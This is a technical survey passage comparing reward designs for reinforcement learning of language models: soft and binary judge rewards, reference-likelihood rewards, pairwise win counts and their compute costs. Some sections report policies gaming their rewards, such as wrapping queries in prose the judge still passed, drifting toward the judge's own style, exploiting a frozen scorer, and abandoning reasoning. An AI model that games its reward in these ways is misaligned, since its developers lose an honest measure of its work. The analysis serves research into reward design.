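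| log q | +21.0 | +5.7 | +13.3 |
| Log-odds | +15.0 | +3.7 | +9.3 |
| q | +17.7 | +0.3 | +9.0 |
| Cutoff at 0.5 | +11.7 | +3.0 | +7.3 |

The logarithm did best on both tasks. Each average has a standard error of about 2 points, so the logarithm's 6-point lead over the cutoff is probably more than chance, but the other three forms are too close to rank. The standard errors cover only the choice of validation questions, not variation between runs, because each form was run once. The judge was also asked whether it had written the answer itself, not whether the answer was correct, so the logarithm might not be the best form for an ordinary judge.

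The logarithm also has no lower limit, so one response with a tiny probability can dominate its group. The same paper clips q to the range 0.000001 to 0.999999 before taking the logarithm, but that still allows a reward as low as −13.8.

### Soft and binary rewards on examination questions

The largest direct comparison comes from Su and colleagues, who trained 7-billion-parameter policies on their college examination questions. They used three training algorithms and two judges. The judges were Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and RM-7B, a smaller model they trained to imitate it. The binary reward was a sampled verdict and the soft reward was q. The table gives percentage accuracy on 6,000 test questions. The untrained policy scored 15.0.

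| Algorithm | Judge | Binary | Soft | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Qwen2.5-72B | 26.6 | 30.3 | 3.7 |
| REINFORCE | RM-7B | 27.3 | 31.2 | 3.9 |
| RLOO | Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4 | 30.6 | 2.2 |
| RLOO | RM-7B | 28.1 | 30.0 | 1.9 |
| GRPO | Qwen2.5-72B | 25.5 | 27.0 | 1.5 |
| GRPO | RM-7B | 25.0 | 30.3 | 5.3 |

The soft reward did better in all six pairings, by 1.5 to 5.3 points. (The paper's text instead gives the range as 2.2 to 5.0.) It also did better in each of the five subject groups within every pairing. With two other starting models, both trained with RLOO, it did better in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 4.8 points.

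On school mathematics, the soft reward lost its advantage, scoring lower in five of six pairings, though never by more than 0.8 points. The variance argument may explain this. On 3,000 responses to mathematics training questions, 91% of RM-7B's scores were below 0.1 or at least 0.9, where a sampled verdict has little noise to remove. With REINFORCE and RLOO, the soft reward can help only by reducing noise, because its average update is the same as the sampled verdict's. If this explanation is right, the judge's scores on the examination questions should be less extreme, but Su and colleagues give the distribution only for mathematics.

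Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked the test answers, but it was also the training judge in half of the runs and taught the judge used in the other half. A policy that had learned to exploit its errors would therefore score well. Su and colleagues compared 500 of its verdicts with human labels and found 92.9% agreement, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.83. Agreement was lowest in the applied sciences, at 89.1%. The overall disagreement rate of 7.1% is larger than the gap between soft and binary rewards in any pairing. These errors would distort the comparison only if they favoured one kind of policy, which the human check didn't test.

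Tests with answer keys avoid this problem. Su and colleagues measured the accuracy of the policies trained with RLOO on five mathematics and three general benchmarks. The policy trained on RM-7B's soft reward averaged 50.6% on the mathematics benchmarks and 34.0% on the general ones, compared with 49.6% and 31.7% for a policy trained on exact matching. The comparison included no policy trained on a judge's binary verdicts, so these results support using a judge but don't show that its reward should be soft.

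### Training a small judge to give useful probabilities

An ordinary small model can be a poor soft judge. When Su and colleagues used the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to supply the reward, the policy scored 10.9% with REINFORCE and 0.3% with RLOO, both worse than the untrained policy. But with GRPO it scored 27.1%, about the same as with the 72-billion-parameter judge.

Su and colleagues suggest that small models are underconfident, giving low probabilities to correct answers even when their verdicts would be right. This fits the GRPO result, since GRPO cancels a uniform shift or shrinkage of the scores within a group. But low rewards on their own should only slow REINFORCE and RLOO, so the drop below the untrained policy needs further explanation.

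To make RM-7B, Su and colleagues trained a policy on 40,000 questions, sampling four responses to each, and the large judge marked every response pass or fail. They saved all 160,000 responses and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict the verdicts. The responses came from every stage of training, so they included the formatting faults and changing quality found in actual use. The 40,000 questions did not appear in the later experiments.

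RM-7B's teacher gave only labels of 0 and 1, but the probabilities RM-7B learned from them were useful. If similar answers sometimes pass and sometimes fail, a model trained to predict the verdicts does best by giving a probability in between, so RM-7B's scores can reflect uncertainty that no single label shows.

### Soft judges without a reference answer

A soft judge can also work on questions without reference answers. Shen and colleagues tested this with 200 school mathematics questions, each paired with one correct and one wrong solution. Qwen3-8B gave the correct solution the higher q for 88.0% of the questions. A judge that rated solutions from 1 to 10 preferred the correct one for 86.5%, even though it also had a reference solution. The test favours continuous scores somewhat, because ties counted as errors.

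They then trained a 125-million-parameter policy on q alone, using 385,000 questions without answers. Its accuracy rose to 33.1%, compared with 30.5% for a policy rewarded for correct answers on about 7,400 labelled questions. The much larger set of questions probably explains part of the difference. A 350-million-parameter policy trained only on q collapsed, which Shen and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. They did not train any policy on hard yes-or-no verdicts from the same judge, so the experiments don't measure what the soft reward adds.

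*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* also trains with an ordinary correctness judge, using log q as the reward and no reference answer. This raised average accuracy over three runs per task from 57.9% to 71.7% on commonsense questions, from 55.7% to 68.9% on school mathematics and from 38.8% to 45.7% on programming. Training with rewards from an exact checker reached 69.0%, 71.9% and 47.0%, respectively.

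On a fourth task, writing database queries, two runs reached about 61% and the third scored 0%. In the failed run, the policy had started wrapping its queries in explanatory prose, which the evaluation program rejected. Of the last 400 training responses, 391 had this format, and the judge gave 270 of them a q above 0.5. The judge's prompt covered only correctness, so it included no instruction to penalize the format.

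### Written reasoning pushes probabilities to the extremes

If a judge writes a critique before its verdict, the critique usually determines the verdict. After a sentence such as "the number is therefore wrong", a negative verdict is nearly certain, so q is close to 0. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues trained a judge to reason about chat responses and found that 42.3% of its probabilities were below 0.1, 46.0% were above 0.9 and only 11.7% were in between.

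Asking the judge for an explanation before the rating also makes its ratings more concentrated. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, it cut the standard deviation of the rating distribution from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also lowered the average rating's accuracy at picking the preferred response, from 88.0% to 87.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 72.7% for Llama.

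The uncertainty doesn't disappear, but moves from the verdict to the critique. If the judge samples a critique t and then has a pass probability of q_t, the variance of a sampled verdict splits into two parts:

Var(z) = E[q_t(1 − q_t)] + Var(q_t).

Reading the probability removes only the first part of the variance. Suppose 70% of critiques end with a q_t of 0.98 and 30% with 0.02. A sampled verdict then has a variance of 0.213, of which the first part makes up 0.020. The soft reward therefore removes only 9% of the noise, because the verdict is mostly settled by the time the judge finishes the critique.

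The *RRC* experiments cast doubt on two obvious remedies. One is to remove the critique, which should restore the spread. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, this improved the trained policy on four of five tests, by 0.2 to 2.4 points, and lowered its score on the fifth by 0.7. The other is to average the probabilities over several critiques, which should remove the second part of the variance. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the averaged reward led to a score of 30.1% on AlpacaEval2, a set of 805 chat prompts, compared with 31.4% for a single probability. Collapsed probabilities are therefore unlikely to be the only problem with this reward.

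Extreme probabilities are sometimes appropriate. Although RM-7B writes no critique, 91% of its scores on mathematics were near 0 or 1, because most final answers either match the reference or don't. The quality of a chat response or a summary varies by degrees, so the same distribution there would mean that the scores miss real differences. A developer can check by having the judge score responses of known middling quality, such as the partial answer about the moons. If these also score near 0 or 1, the soft reward adds little to a pass-fail verdict.

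### Confidence and quality

A judge is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the responses it scores at 0.8 are correct. GRPO doesn't need a calibrated judge, because an error that shifts every score in a group equally cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, the judge's average probability on school mathematics was 0.37 lower than the share of correct answers, but accuracy still rose by 13 points.

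Errors that differ between responses to the same prompt do not cancel. A judge may be more confident in an answer because the answer uses the reference's wording, sounds decisive or follows a familiar method. Training then favours answers that are easy to recognise as correct. For the moons question, it favours near-copies of the reference over paraphrases, as it does when the reward relies on shared words.

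The judge's confidence can also rise without any gain in quality. In the database experiments, the policy answered each training question in two passes. From the first pass to the second, the average reward probability of its wrong queries rose from 0.36–0.40 to 0.47–0.49, while that of its correct queries stayed near 0.95. The judge was again asked whether it could have written the query, so the wrong queries had come to look more like the judge's own.

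Some of the extra detail is still useful. On the programming task, the same paper examined groups in which all four programs failed, so an exact checker would have given every program a reward of zero. When two failing programs passed different shares of the individual tests, the one that passed more received the higher soft reward 61.8% of the time. This is better than the 50% expected by chance, but the soft reward still ranked 38% of these pairs in the wrong order.

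### Small gaps, full-sized updates

GRPO can turn such weak preferences into strong updates. If the four responses in a group have soft rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. If all four responses are correct later in training, with rewards of 0.991, 0.992, 0.993 and 0.994, the mean is 0.9925 and the standard deviation is 0.00112, but the advantages are the same. Adding the usual 0.0001 to the denominator reduces the largest advantage only to 1.23.

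In the first group, the judge distinguishes a probable failure from a probable pass. In the second, the judge gives every response a pass probability near 1, and the remaining differences in probability may come from a synonym or a comma.

A pass-fail judge would handle the second group better. With greedy decoding, it would pass all four responses and produce no update. With sampling, it would pass all four 97% of the time, and the top response's average advantage would be only about 0.003. The soft reward makes that advantage nearly 400 times as large.

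Using the logarithm or the log-odds doesn't help, because GRPO rescales those too. RLOO avoids the problem because it doesn't rescale. Its largest advantage is 0.4 in the first group and 0.002 in the second. A developer using GRPO can instead set a minimum for the divisor. A minimum of 0.1 leaves the first group unaffected and lowers the largest advantage in the second to 0.015. Rounding q to one decimal place would make the scores in the second group equal.

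It is unclear how much harm the amplification does in practice. Su and colleagues found that GRPO did worse than RLOO with soft rewards from the large judge, at 27.0% against 30.6%, but slightly better with RM-7B, at 30.3% against 30.0%. GRPO also used eight responses per question while RLOO used four, so the algorithm wasn't the only difference between them.

### Rewards from pairwise wins

In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues argue that judges are better at comparing responses than at scoring them, so the reward should come from comparisons. In one version of their method, the judge compares every pair of responses in the group, and a response's reward is 0.1 times its number of wins. In the other, the judge compares each response with a fixed set of *anchors*, which are responses that a reference policy generated before training began. The judge can also vote several times on each comparison.

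For m responses, the first version needs m(m − 1)/2 comparisons and the second needs m·n, where n is the number of anchors. The paper presents anchors as the option that takes less compute, but for a group of eight responses this is true only with three anchors or fewer. The main experiments used eight anchors, which means 64 comparisons instead of 28.

In the comparison method, called the probability reward in the table, the judge compares the sampled response with the policy's own greedy response, and the reward is the probability that the judge prefers the sampled one. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter policy that reasons before answering, with judges of the same size. AlpacaEval2 and WildBench use language models as graders, while MATH-500 has an answer key.

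| Reward | Judge calls per group | AlpacaEval2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Preference reward model | 8 | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Probability | 8 | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 28 | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins within the group, 8 votes | 224 | 40.0 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 64 | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
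| Wins against anchors, 8 votes | 512 | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

The main gain on AlpacaEval2, from 35.8% to 41.3%, therefore comes from comparing a method that uses 8 judge calls per group with one that uses 512. Much of the gain remains without voting, and the improvement on MATH-500 can't come from a biased grader. To separate the effect of the method from that of the extra computation, Wang and colleagues also gave the probability reward as many judge calls as the win-based rewards. With majority voting, it reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval2, while the two win-based rewards reached 36.4% and 35.8%. Wang and colleagues ran this test only with 3-billion-parameter judges, and they didn't report repeated training runs or human ratings.

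Counting wins within a group doesn't solve the problem of small gaps. Wang and colleagues argue that close responses win a similar number of comparisons, but a complete ranking still puts neighbours one full win apart, even if they are equally good. Anchors handle this better because equally good responses can beat the same anchors and tie. But if every response beats every anchor, the whole group ties and provides no training signal. This becomes more likely as the policy improves and the anchors stay the same.

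The experiments also do not compare win counts with the soft judge that did well on examination questions. That judge was given a reference answer and wrote no critique. Wang and colleagues measured the probabilities of a judge that scores one response at a time, but did not train a policy on them. They also did not try ranking the responses in a group by their probabilities and using the ranks as rewards. That would need only eight judge calls and would show whether the gain comes from comparing responses directly or just from spacing the rewards evenly.

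## Using the probability of the reference answer instead of a judge

A soft judge takes the policy's answer and outputs the probability of a passing verdict. A reference-likelihood reward is instead based on the probability that a model, usually the policy itself, assigns to the reference answer given the policy's reasoning. It requires no verdict and ignores the answer the policy gave.

### From reasoning to a reward

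The calculation takes four steps:

1. The policy reads the question x and writes its reasoning z.
2. A program puts the reference answer a* where the policy's own answer would go.
3. The model processes this text once, without generating anything, and returns a probability p_t for each token of the reference.
4. The program combines these probabilities into one number.

The reward therefore measures only the reasoning. Two responses with the same reasoning get the same reward, even if one concludes "zero moons" and the other "two moons".

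*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriFree, which uses the probability the policy assigns to the whole reference answer after its reasoning as the reward. If the reference is the only correct string, this probability is exactly the policy's chance of answering correctly after that reasoning. In that case, VeriFree has the same average update as exact matching but less noise, because it uses the expected verdict instead of a sampled one.

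VeriFree's update has two parts. The first makes reasoning with an above-average reward more likely, and the second trains the policy to write the reference answer after its reasoning, in proportion to the reward. Two earlier methods give the second part full weight regardless of the reasoning. If the reasoning ends with 7 apples and the reference is 6, they train the policy to write "6" after reasoning that supports 7. VeriFree mostly avoids this because such reasoning gets a low reward.

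### Product, mean and logarithm

There are four common ways to combine the token probabilities. The last two columns show an example from *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) in which the reference answer has three tokens. The first token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05, while the others stay at 0.7 and 0.9.

| Reward | Formula | First token 0.01 | First token 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability (VeriFree) | p₁ × … × p_n | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
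| Mean token probability (RLPR) | (p₁ + … + p_n) / n | 0.537 | 0.550 |
| Log-probability, summed | log p₁ + … + log p_n | −5.07 | −3.46 |
| Log-probability per token | (log p₁ + … + log p_n) / n | −1.69 | −1.15 |

The product of the token probabilities grows fivefold, while their mean grows by only 2.5%. Yu and colleagues prefer the mean because a small change like this may come from just a synonym.

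Under GRPO, however, the product and the mean give identical advantages in this example, because each is a shifted and scaled version of the other. If p is the first token's probability, the product is 0.63p and the mean is p/3 + 0.533. With a third response whose first token has a probability of 0.9, both give advantages of −0.76, −0.66 and +1.41. The logarithm gives −1.09, −0.23 and +1.32, so it is the most sensitive of the three to the change from 0.01 to 0.05.

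The product and the mean of the token probabilities give different results when several probabilities vary. In this example, the reference is "Mercury and Venus each have zero moons", each word is one token, and each token has a probability of 0.9 unless stated otherwise. The reasoning behind the paraphrase makes different wording more likely, so "Mercury" gets 0.3 and "zero" 0.5. The reasoning behind the altered copy leads to the conclusion that there are two moons, so "zero" gets 0.01. The reasoning behind the partial answer leaves doubt about Venus, so "and" gets 0.2 and "zero" 0.5. The table shows the rewards, with GRPO advantages in brackets.

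| Reasoning behind the | Sequence probability | Mean token probability | Summed log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 0.478 (+1.71) | 0.900 (+1.71) | −0.74 (+1.29) |
| Paraphrase | 0.089 (−0.37) | 0.757 (−0.58) | −2.42 (+0.24) |
| Altered copy | 0.005 (−0.81) | 0.773 (−0.33) | −5.24 (−1.51) |
| Partial answer | 0.059 (−0.53) | 0.743 (−0.80) | −2.83 (−0.01) |

The mean ranks the false conclusion second because six easy words outweigh the one word that matters. The product ranks the responses correctly but discourages the correct reasoning behind the paraphrase. Only the logarithm encourages both correct responses, though it still favours the one closer to the reference's wording.

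Dividing the log-probability by the reference length n makes no difference under GRPO, since all responses to a prompt share one reference. Under RLOO, the undivided sum gives prompts with long references more influence.

### Early results against verifiers

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions with references shorter than seven tokens. They compared VeriFree with a reward from a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, a model trained to check answers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, VeriFree scored 46.9% to the verifier's 47.0% with the smallest Qwen3 model, 63.5% to 63.0% with the middle one and 67.2% to 65.9% with the largest. The verifier's reward also included penalties for bad formatting and for answers whose length differed from the reference's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the verifier.

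Yu and colleagues removed the limit on reference length and trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions. The table gives average accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.9 |
| Sequence probability (VeriFree) | 49.4 |
| Trained verifier model | 52.0 |
| Rule-based checker | 52.6 |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | 53.6 |

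The formula used to calculate the probability mattered more than whether the reward came from a probability or a verifier. When Yu and colleagues replaced the mean token probability with the sequence likelihood in their own set-up, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the starting model's 41.4%.

RLPR also subtracts the score the reference answer gets with no reasoning, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. Removing this step lowered the TheoremQA score by 2.7 points. The subtraction cancels within a group, but the clipping doesn't, because it gives zero reward to all reasoning that made the reference answer less probable.

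Later studies have found exceptions to both results. In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on 50,000 university-level questions. VeriFree averaged 44.9% and 48.4% on six benchmarks, below a verifier model (47.7% and 51.8%) and even exact matching (46.5% and 49.5%). RLPR's lead over VeriFree also depends on the test. In *DARL*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) evaluated both on seven benchmarks of logic, programming and writing, where VeriFree averaged 43.6 and RLPR 37.0.

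### Short answers that a program can check

The broadest comparison of the formulas is in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, by Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026). They trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B on two mathematics datasets with short answers, MATH (about 7,000 problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). For each reward, they used RLOO with 32 responses per question. The binary reward gave full credit only for an exact match, and a small credit for wrong answers in the right format. The table shows percentage accuracy with greedy decoding, averaged over two runs for the reinforcement learning methods.

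| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 21.2 | 10.1 | 14.0 |
| Fine-tuning on answers, no reasoning | 14.4 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Binary reward | 42.7 | 55.9 | 28.6 | 38.3 |
| Sequence probability | 44.2 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 38.7 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 | 57.4 | 30.8 | 39.2 |
| Log-probability, summed | 43.3 | 56.8 | 32.4 | 37.9 |
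| Log-probability per token | 43.7 | 56.1 | 32.2 | 38.1 |

No formula is clearly best. The likelihood rewards beat the binary reward in 14 of 16 comparisons, mostly by a point or two. Both exceptions involve logarithmic rewards with Qwen on DeepScaleR.

When Qwen samples its answers at temperature 1, its accuracy on MATH drops to 44.2% with the summed log-probability as the reward, but stays at 55.4% with the binary reward and 53.3% with the sequence probability. The logarithm heavily penalises a policy that gives the reference answer almost no probability, so the policy learns to spread probability over several plausible answers, and sampling often picks a wrong one. The sequence-probability reward is nearly the same whether the reference answer has a probability of 0.01 or zero, so the policy can be confidently wrong with little penalty.

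*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) also compared a binary reward with a summed log-probability reward, using identical training data. They averaged 31.48% and 31.49%, respectively, on seven mathematics and science benchmarks. The log-probability reward did better on all four general-knowledge benchmarks, averaging 36.4% against 34.6%.

### Long answers and vanishing reasoning

Kwiatkowski and colleagues then trained on tasks with long reference answers, using about 50,000 mathematical proofs and about 50,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. No program could check the answers, so they measured the perplexity of the reference. A perplexity of 3 means that the reference's tokens had a typical probability of one in three, and a lower perplexity is better. The last column gives the average length of the reasoning in tokens, before and after training on the summed log-probability.

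| Policy and task | Start | Sequence probability | Mean token probability | Summed log-probability | Fine-tuning, no reasoning | Reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 474 → 9 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.78 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 226 → 5 |
| Llama, instructions | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.59 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 134 → 14 |
| Qwen, instructions | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.46 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 84 → 17 |

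The policies learned nothing about the proofs when the reward was the sequence probability. A reference of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one in three, has a total probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, so under RLOO every advantage is practically zero. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't help, because the small constant in the denominator is far larger than any such reward. Taking the logarithm of the probability preserves the signal, since a tenfold increase in probability always adds 2.3 to the logarithm.

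On long answers, the log-probability reward's only success was matching ordinary fine-tuning. By the end of training, the policies had almost stopped reasoning, and most of the improvement came from learning to predict the reference directly. The reward also optimises something close to perplexity, and nobody graded the answers these policies wrote.

On the mathematics questions with short answers, the reasoning also became shorter at first under the log-probability reward, but its length later recovered. Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the initial drop to the starting models. They sampled 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 problems and found that, within a problem, shorter reasoning tended to make the reference answer more probable. Reinforcement learning therefore favoured shorter reasoning before the policy had learned to reason usefully.

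They tried three remedies. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model and a penalty for short reasoning both preserved the length of the reasoning, but made the reference less probable. The third remedy was to first train the model to predict references after its own reasoning. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the final perplexity only matched that of fine-tuning. Much longer training might change this, because JEPO, a variant that takes the logarithm of the group's average probability, eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers in its inventors' experiments, which ran about ten times as long.

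NOVER, a method described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), instead favors longer reasoning. It ranks responses by the perplexity of the reference answer, but first divides the average log-probability by 1 + log |z|, where |z| is the length of the reasoning. If two pieces of reasoning make the reference answer equally probable, the longer one gets the lower perplexity. Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not test NOVER.

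*Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) found that as reasoning grows longer, the reference answer's probability often settles into a narrow range. GRPO then magnifies the small differences that remain. To counter this, the paper's method samples fewer prompts prone to the problem and penalises needless length when the rewards converge. It beat the best earlier method of the same kind on six of seven benchmarks, by up to 4.0%. RLPR uses a simpler filter that drops prompts whose rewards vary little. Without this filter, accuracy on TheoremQA fell by 2.9 points.

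### Correct answers in other words

Treating the reference as the only correct string penalises reasoning that leads to a correct answer worded differently. To test how much this matters, Zhou and colleagues added other correct forms of each answer to a mathematics training set, and accuracy improved slightly. The effect could be larger for answers written as sentences, because their wording varies much more than that of mathematical answers.

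Xiao and colleagues score the policy's answer as well as its reasoning. For an answer a, their reward is

R(a) = Σ_j π(a | s_j) π(a* | s_j) / Σ_j π(a | s_j),

where s_1, s_2 and so on are the pieces of reasoning in the response group and π is the policy's probability. This is an average of the reference's probability that gives most weight to reasoning likely to produce a. An answer scores well if the reasoning that leads to it would also lead to the reference.

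For the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference "No", the policy wrote 16 correct answers in ten different wordings. All earned a positive reward, but answers that fitted fewer of the other pieces of reasoning earned less, so training would discourage some correct wordings. In another example, the reference was 14, and the answers 14, 13 and 94 earned rewards of 0.752, 0.313 and 0.00004. Although 13 is wrong, its advantage in a group of these three would be only slightly negative.

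This reward averaged 48.7% and 52.3% in the experiments where the verifier model reached 47.7% and 51.8%. This reward and VeriFree's both have an expected value equal to the probability of an exact match, yet this one scored about four points higher with both models. Two rewards with the same expected value can therefore train quite different policies, because they divide credit differently among responses.

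*DARL* adds a bonus to RLPR's reward when the policy finds its own answer slightly less probable than the reference. The reward is

0.99 · r(a*) + 0.01 · Δ, with Δ = r(a*) − r(a),

where r is the mean token probability. The bonus applies only if Δ is positive and no more than a tenth of r(a*). On the logic, programming and writing benchmarks, the average rose from RLPR's 37.0 to 46.5, which Huang and colleagues attribute to more varied answers.

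The bonus probably explains only part of that gain. It is at most a thousandth of r(a*), so it matters only in groups whose rewards are nearly equal. Huang and colleagues also trained a version without the bonus, which should be equivalent to RLPR. That version scored 42.4 on English logic puzzles, compared with 31.9 for the RLPR baseline and 43.9 for the full method. Most of the improvement on this test therefore came from another difference between the runs.

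### When the scorer changes with the policy

If the policy supplies the probabilities, every update also changes the scorer. The reward can then rise because the policy has memorised the references or their style, even if its reasoning has not improved. In the long-answer experiments, an extreme case, the references became more probable while the reasoning disappeared.

A frozen scorer, a separate model that never changes, prevents this. In *BOW*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained policies to reason about the next word of a story. The scorer reads only this reasoning, not the story, and the reward is the probability it gives to the actual next word. Any rise in the reward must therefore come from what the policy writes. But the policy can still exploit the scorer, and sometimes did, by naming its top guess instead of describing the possibilities. The researchers added a penalty when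 the scorer's predictions from the reasoning differed too much from its predictions from the story. They did not compare frozen and changing scorers with everything else equal, so the paper does not show how much freezing helps.

### Soft and hard rewards without a reference

The reward depends even more on the policy when there is no reference answer. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied rewards based on agreement within a group of the policy's own responses. The hard reward is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for the others. The soft reward is the share of responses that give the same answer, so it is computed from answer counts, not token probabilities.

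Tan and colleagues measure each reward's average distance from the truth, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the most common answer is correct, the hard reward has no error. If it is wrong, let p_w be its share, p_t the share of the true answer and p_j the shares of the rest. The errors are

hard: p_w + p_t
soft: p_w² + p_t(1 − p_t) + Σ p_j².

Tan and colleagues prove that the soft reward is closer to the truth than the majority-vote reward if the true answer is the second most common. For example, if the most common wrong answer has a share of 0.5, the true answer 0.3 and another wrong answer 0.2, the error is 0.50 for the soft reward and 0.80 for the majority-vote reward.

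Their condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. No p_j can exceed p_w, so Σ p_j² is at most p_w(1 − p_w − p_t), and the hard error exceeds the soft one by at least p_t(p_w + p_t). The soft reward is therefore closer to the truth whenever the most common answer is wrong and the true answer appears in the group. If the true answer in the example is instead the one with a share of 0.2, the hard error is 0.70 and the soft error is 0.50. The hard reward is better when the most common answer is correct, so the choice depends on how often that happens.

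The soft reward can still train the policy towards a wrong answer, even though its error is smaller. Suppose the wrong majority answer has a share of 0.5, the true answer 0.3 and a third answer 0.2. Under GRPO, the soft reward gives the majority answer an advantage of +0.96 and the true answer −0.64. The hard reward gives them +1 and −1, so it penalises the true answer more but also trains the policy towards the wrong one. Tan and colleagues therefore pool answers from several policies and give the hard reward more weight when the pool is confident. Together with a rule for choosing which responses to train on, this improved results by 6.2% over the best single-policy method and came within 3.6% of training with known answers.

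## What each signal costs to compute

A reference-likelihood reward takes one pass over existing text, while a judge that explains its verdict has to generate new text for every response. This difference affects the compute required more than the choice between a binary and a continuous reward does.

### Reading and writing

A language model reads all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, in one pass through its network, but needs a separate pass for each token it writes. Reading and writing take about the same arithmetic per token, roughly two operations per parameter, but during writing the GPU spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. Generating many texts at once lets them share each fetch, though writing a token still usually takes several times as long as reading one.

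The time needed to score one training step is therefore roughly

T = C · (n_in / s_in + n_out / s_out),

where C is the number of calls to the scorer, n_in and n_out are the tokens it reads and writes per call, and s_in and s_out are its speeds in tokens per second. For a reranker or a one-token soft judge, n_out is at most 1. A scorer that grades one response at a time needs

C = P · G · K · V

calls for P prompts, G responses per prompt, K criteria with a call each and V votes per verdict. A judge that compares every pair of responses needs G(G − 1)/2 calls per prompt instead of G. For the four answers about the moons, that means four calls for a pass-fail judge, six for pairwise comparison and eight for a rubric with two criteria.

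### A worked training step

The numbers in the table are calculated from the following assumptions, not measured. Each training step has 64 prompts and eight responses per prompt, or 512 responses. A question has 100 tokens, a response 500, and the judge's instructions and reference answer 400. A judge that reasons generates 300 tokens per call. The rubric has ten criteria of 30 tokens each, and the judge generates 60 tokens for each criterion. The judge has 8 billion parameters, processes 20,000 input tokens per second and generates 2,000 tokens per second. The reranker has 0.6 billion parameters, processes only the question and the response, and is faster in proportion to its smaller size.

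| Scorer | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | GPU-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reranker | 512 | 307,200 | 0 | 1 |
| One-token soft judge | 512 | 512,000 | 512 | 26 |
| Judge that reasons | 512 | 512,000 | 153,600 | 102 |
| Rubric, all criteria in one call | 512 | 665,600 | 307,200 | 187 |
| Pairwise comparison with reasoning | 1,792 | 2,688,000 | 537,600 | 403 |
| Rubric, one call per criterion | 5,120 | 5,273,600 | 307,200 | 417 |

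At the same speeds, an 8-billion-parameter policy would take 128 seconds to write the 512 responses. The reasoning judge takes nearly as long as the policy, and the rubric with separate calls takes more than three times as long. The reranker is faster mostly because it is smaller, since one with 8 billion parameters would take 15 seconds. Doubling the group size doubles the time for every scorer in the table except pairwise comparison, whose calls rise from 28 to 120 per prompt.

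With separate calls, the judge processes the same response ten times, which takes 264 of the 417 seconds. Many servers can avoid this with prefix caching, which stores the computation for the opening of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt starts the same way. If the criterion comes last in the prompt, the ten calls then take 187 seconds, the same as a single call. Zhang and colleagues, who compared True/False verdicts with ratings on medical and scientific questions, put the criterion before a long set of instructions in their default prompt, so the server would have to process those instructions again for every criterion.

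Leaving out the critiques as well would cut the time to 36 seconds. The verdict-first order, which often produced the best policies in those experiments, allows the same saving. Text after the verdict can't change it, so the program can stop the judge as soon as the verdict appears. The prompt should still ask for a critique, because the request itself can affect the verdict.

### Measured scoring times

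Shen and colleagues, who trained small policies on mathematics with a soft judge, timed several scorers on one GPU. They used 200 problems each from GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of school mathematics problems, and 78 from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table gives the times in seconds. The reranker has 6.7 billion parameters, and the other scorers use Qwen3-8B.

| Scorer | GSM8K | SVAMP | AIME |
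|---|---|---|---|
| One-token soft judge | 49 | 41 | 16 |
| Reranker trained on graded solutions | 56 | 40 | – |
| Average likelihood of the solution's tokens | 93 | 67 | 23 |
| Written grade from a fixed rubric | 152 | 196 | 68 |
| Written grade with a reference solution | 360 | 204 | 82 |

The written grade with a reference took five to seven times as long as the one-token verdict, but 21 times as long with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. The reranker and the one-token judge are of similar size and took similar times, as the formula predicts. The likelihood score also generates no text, but it was slower because the program has to calculate output probabilities at every position in the solution. A reference-likelihood reward needs these probabilities only for the reference answer, so it should take little extra time when the reference is short.

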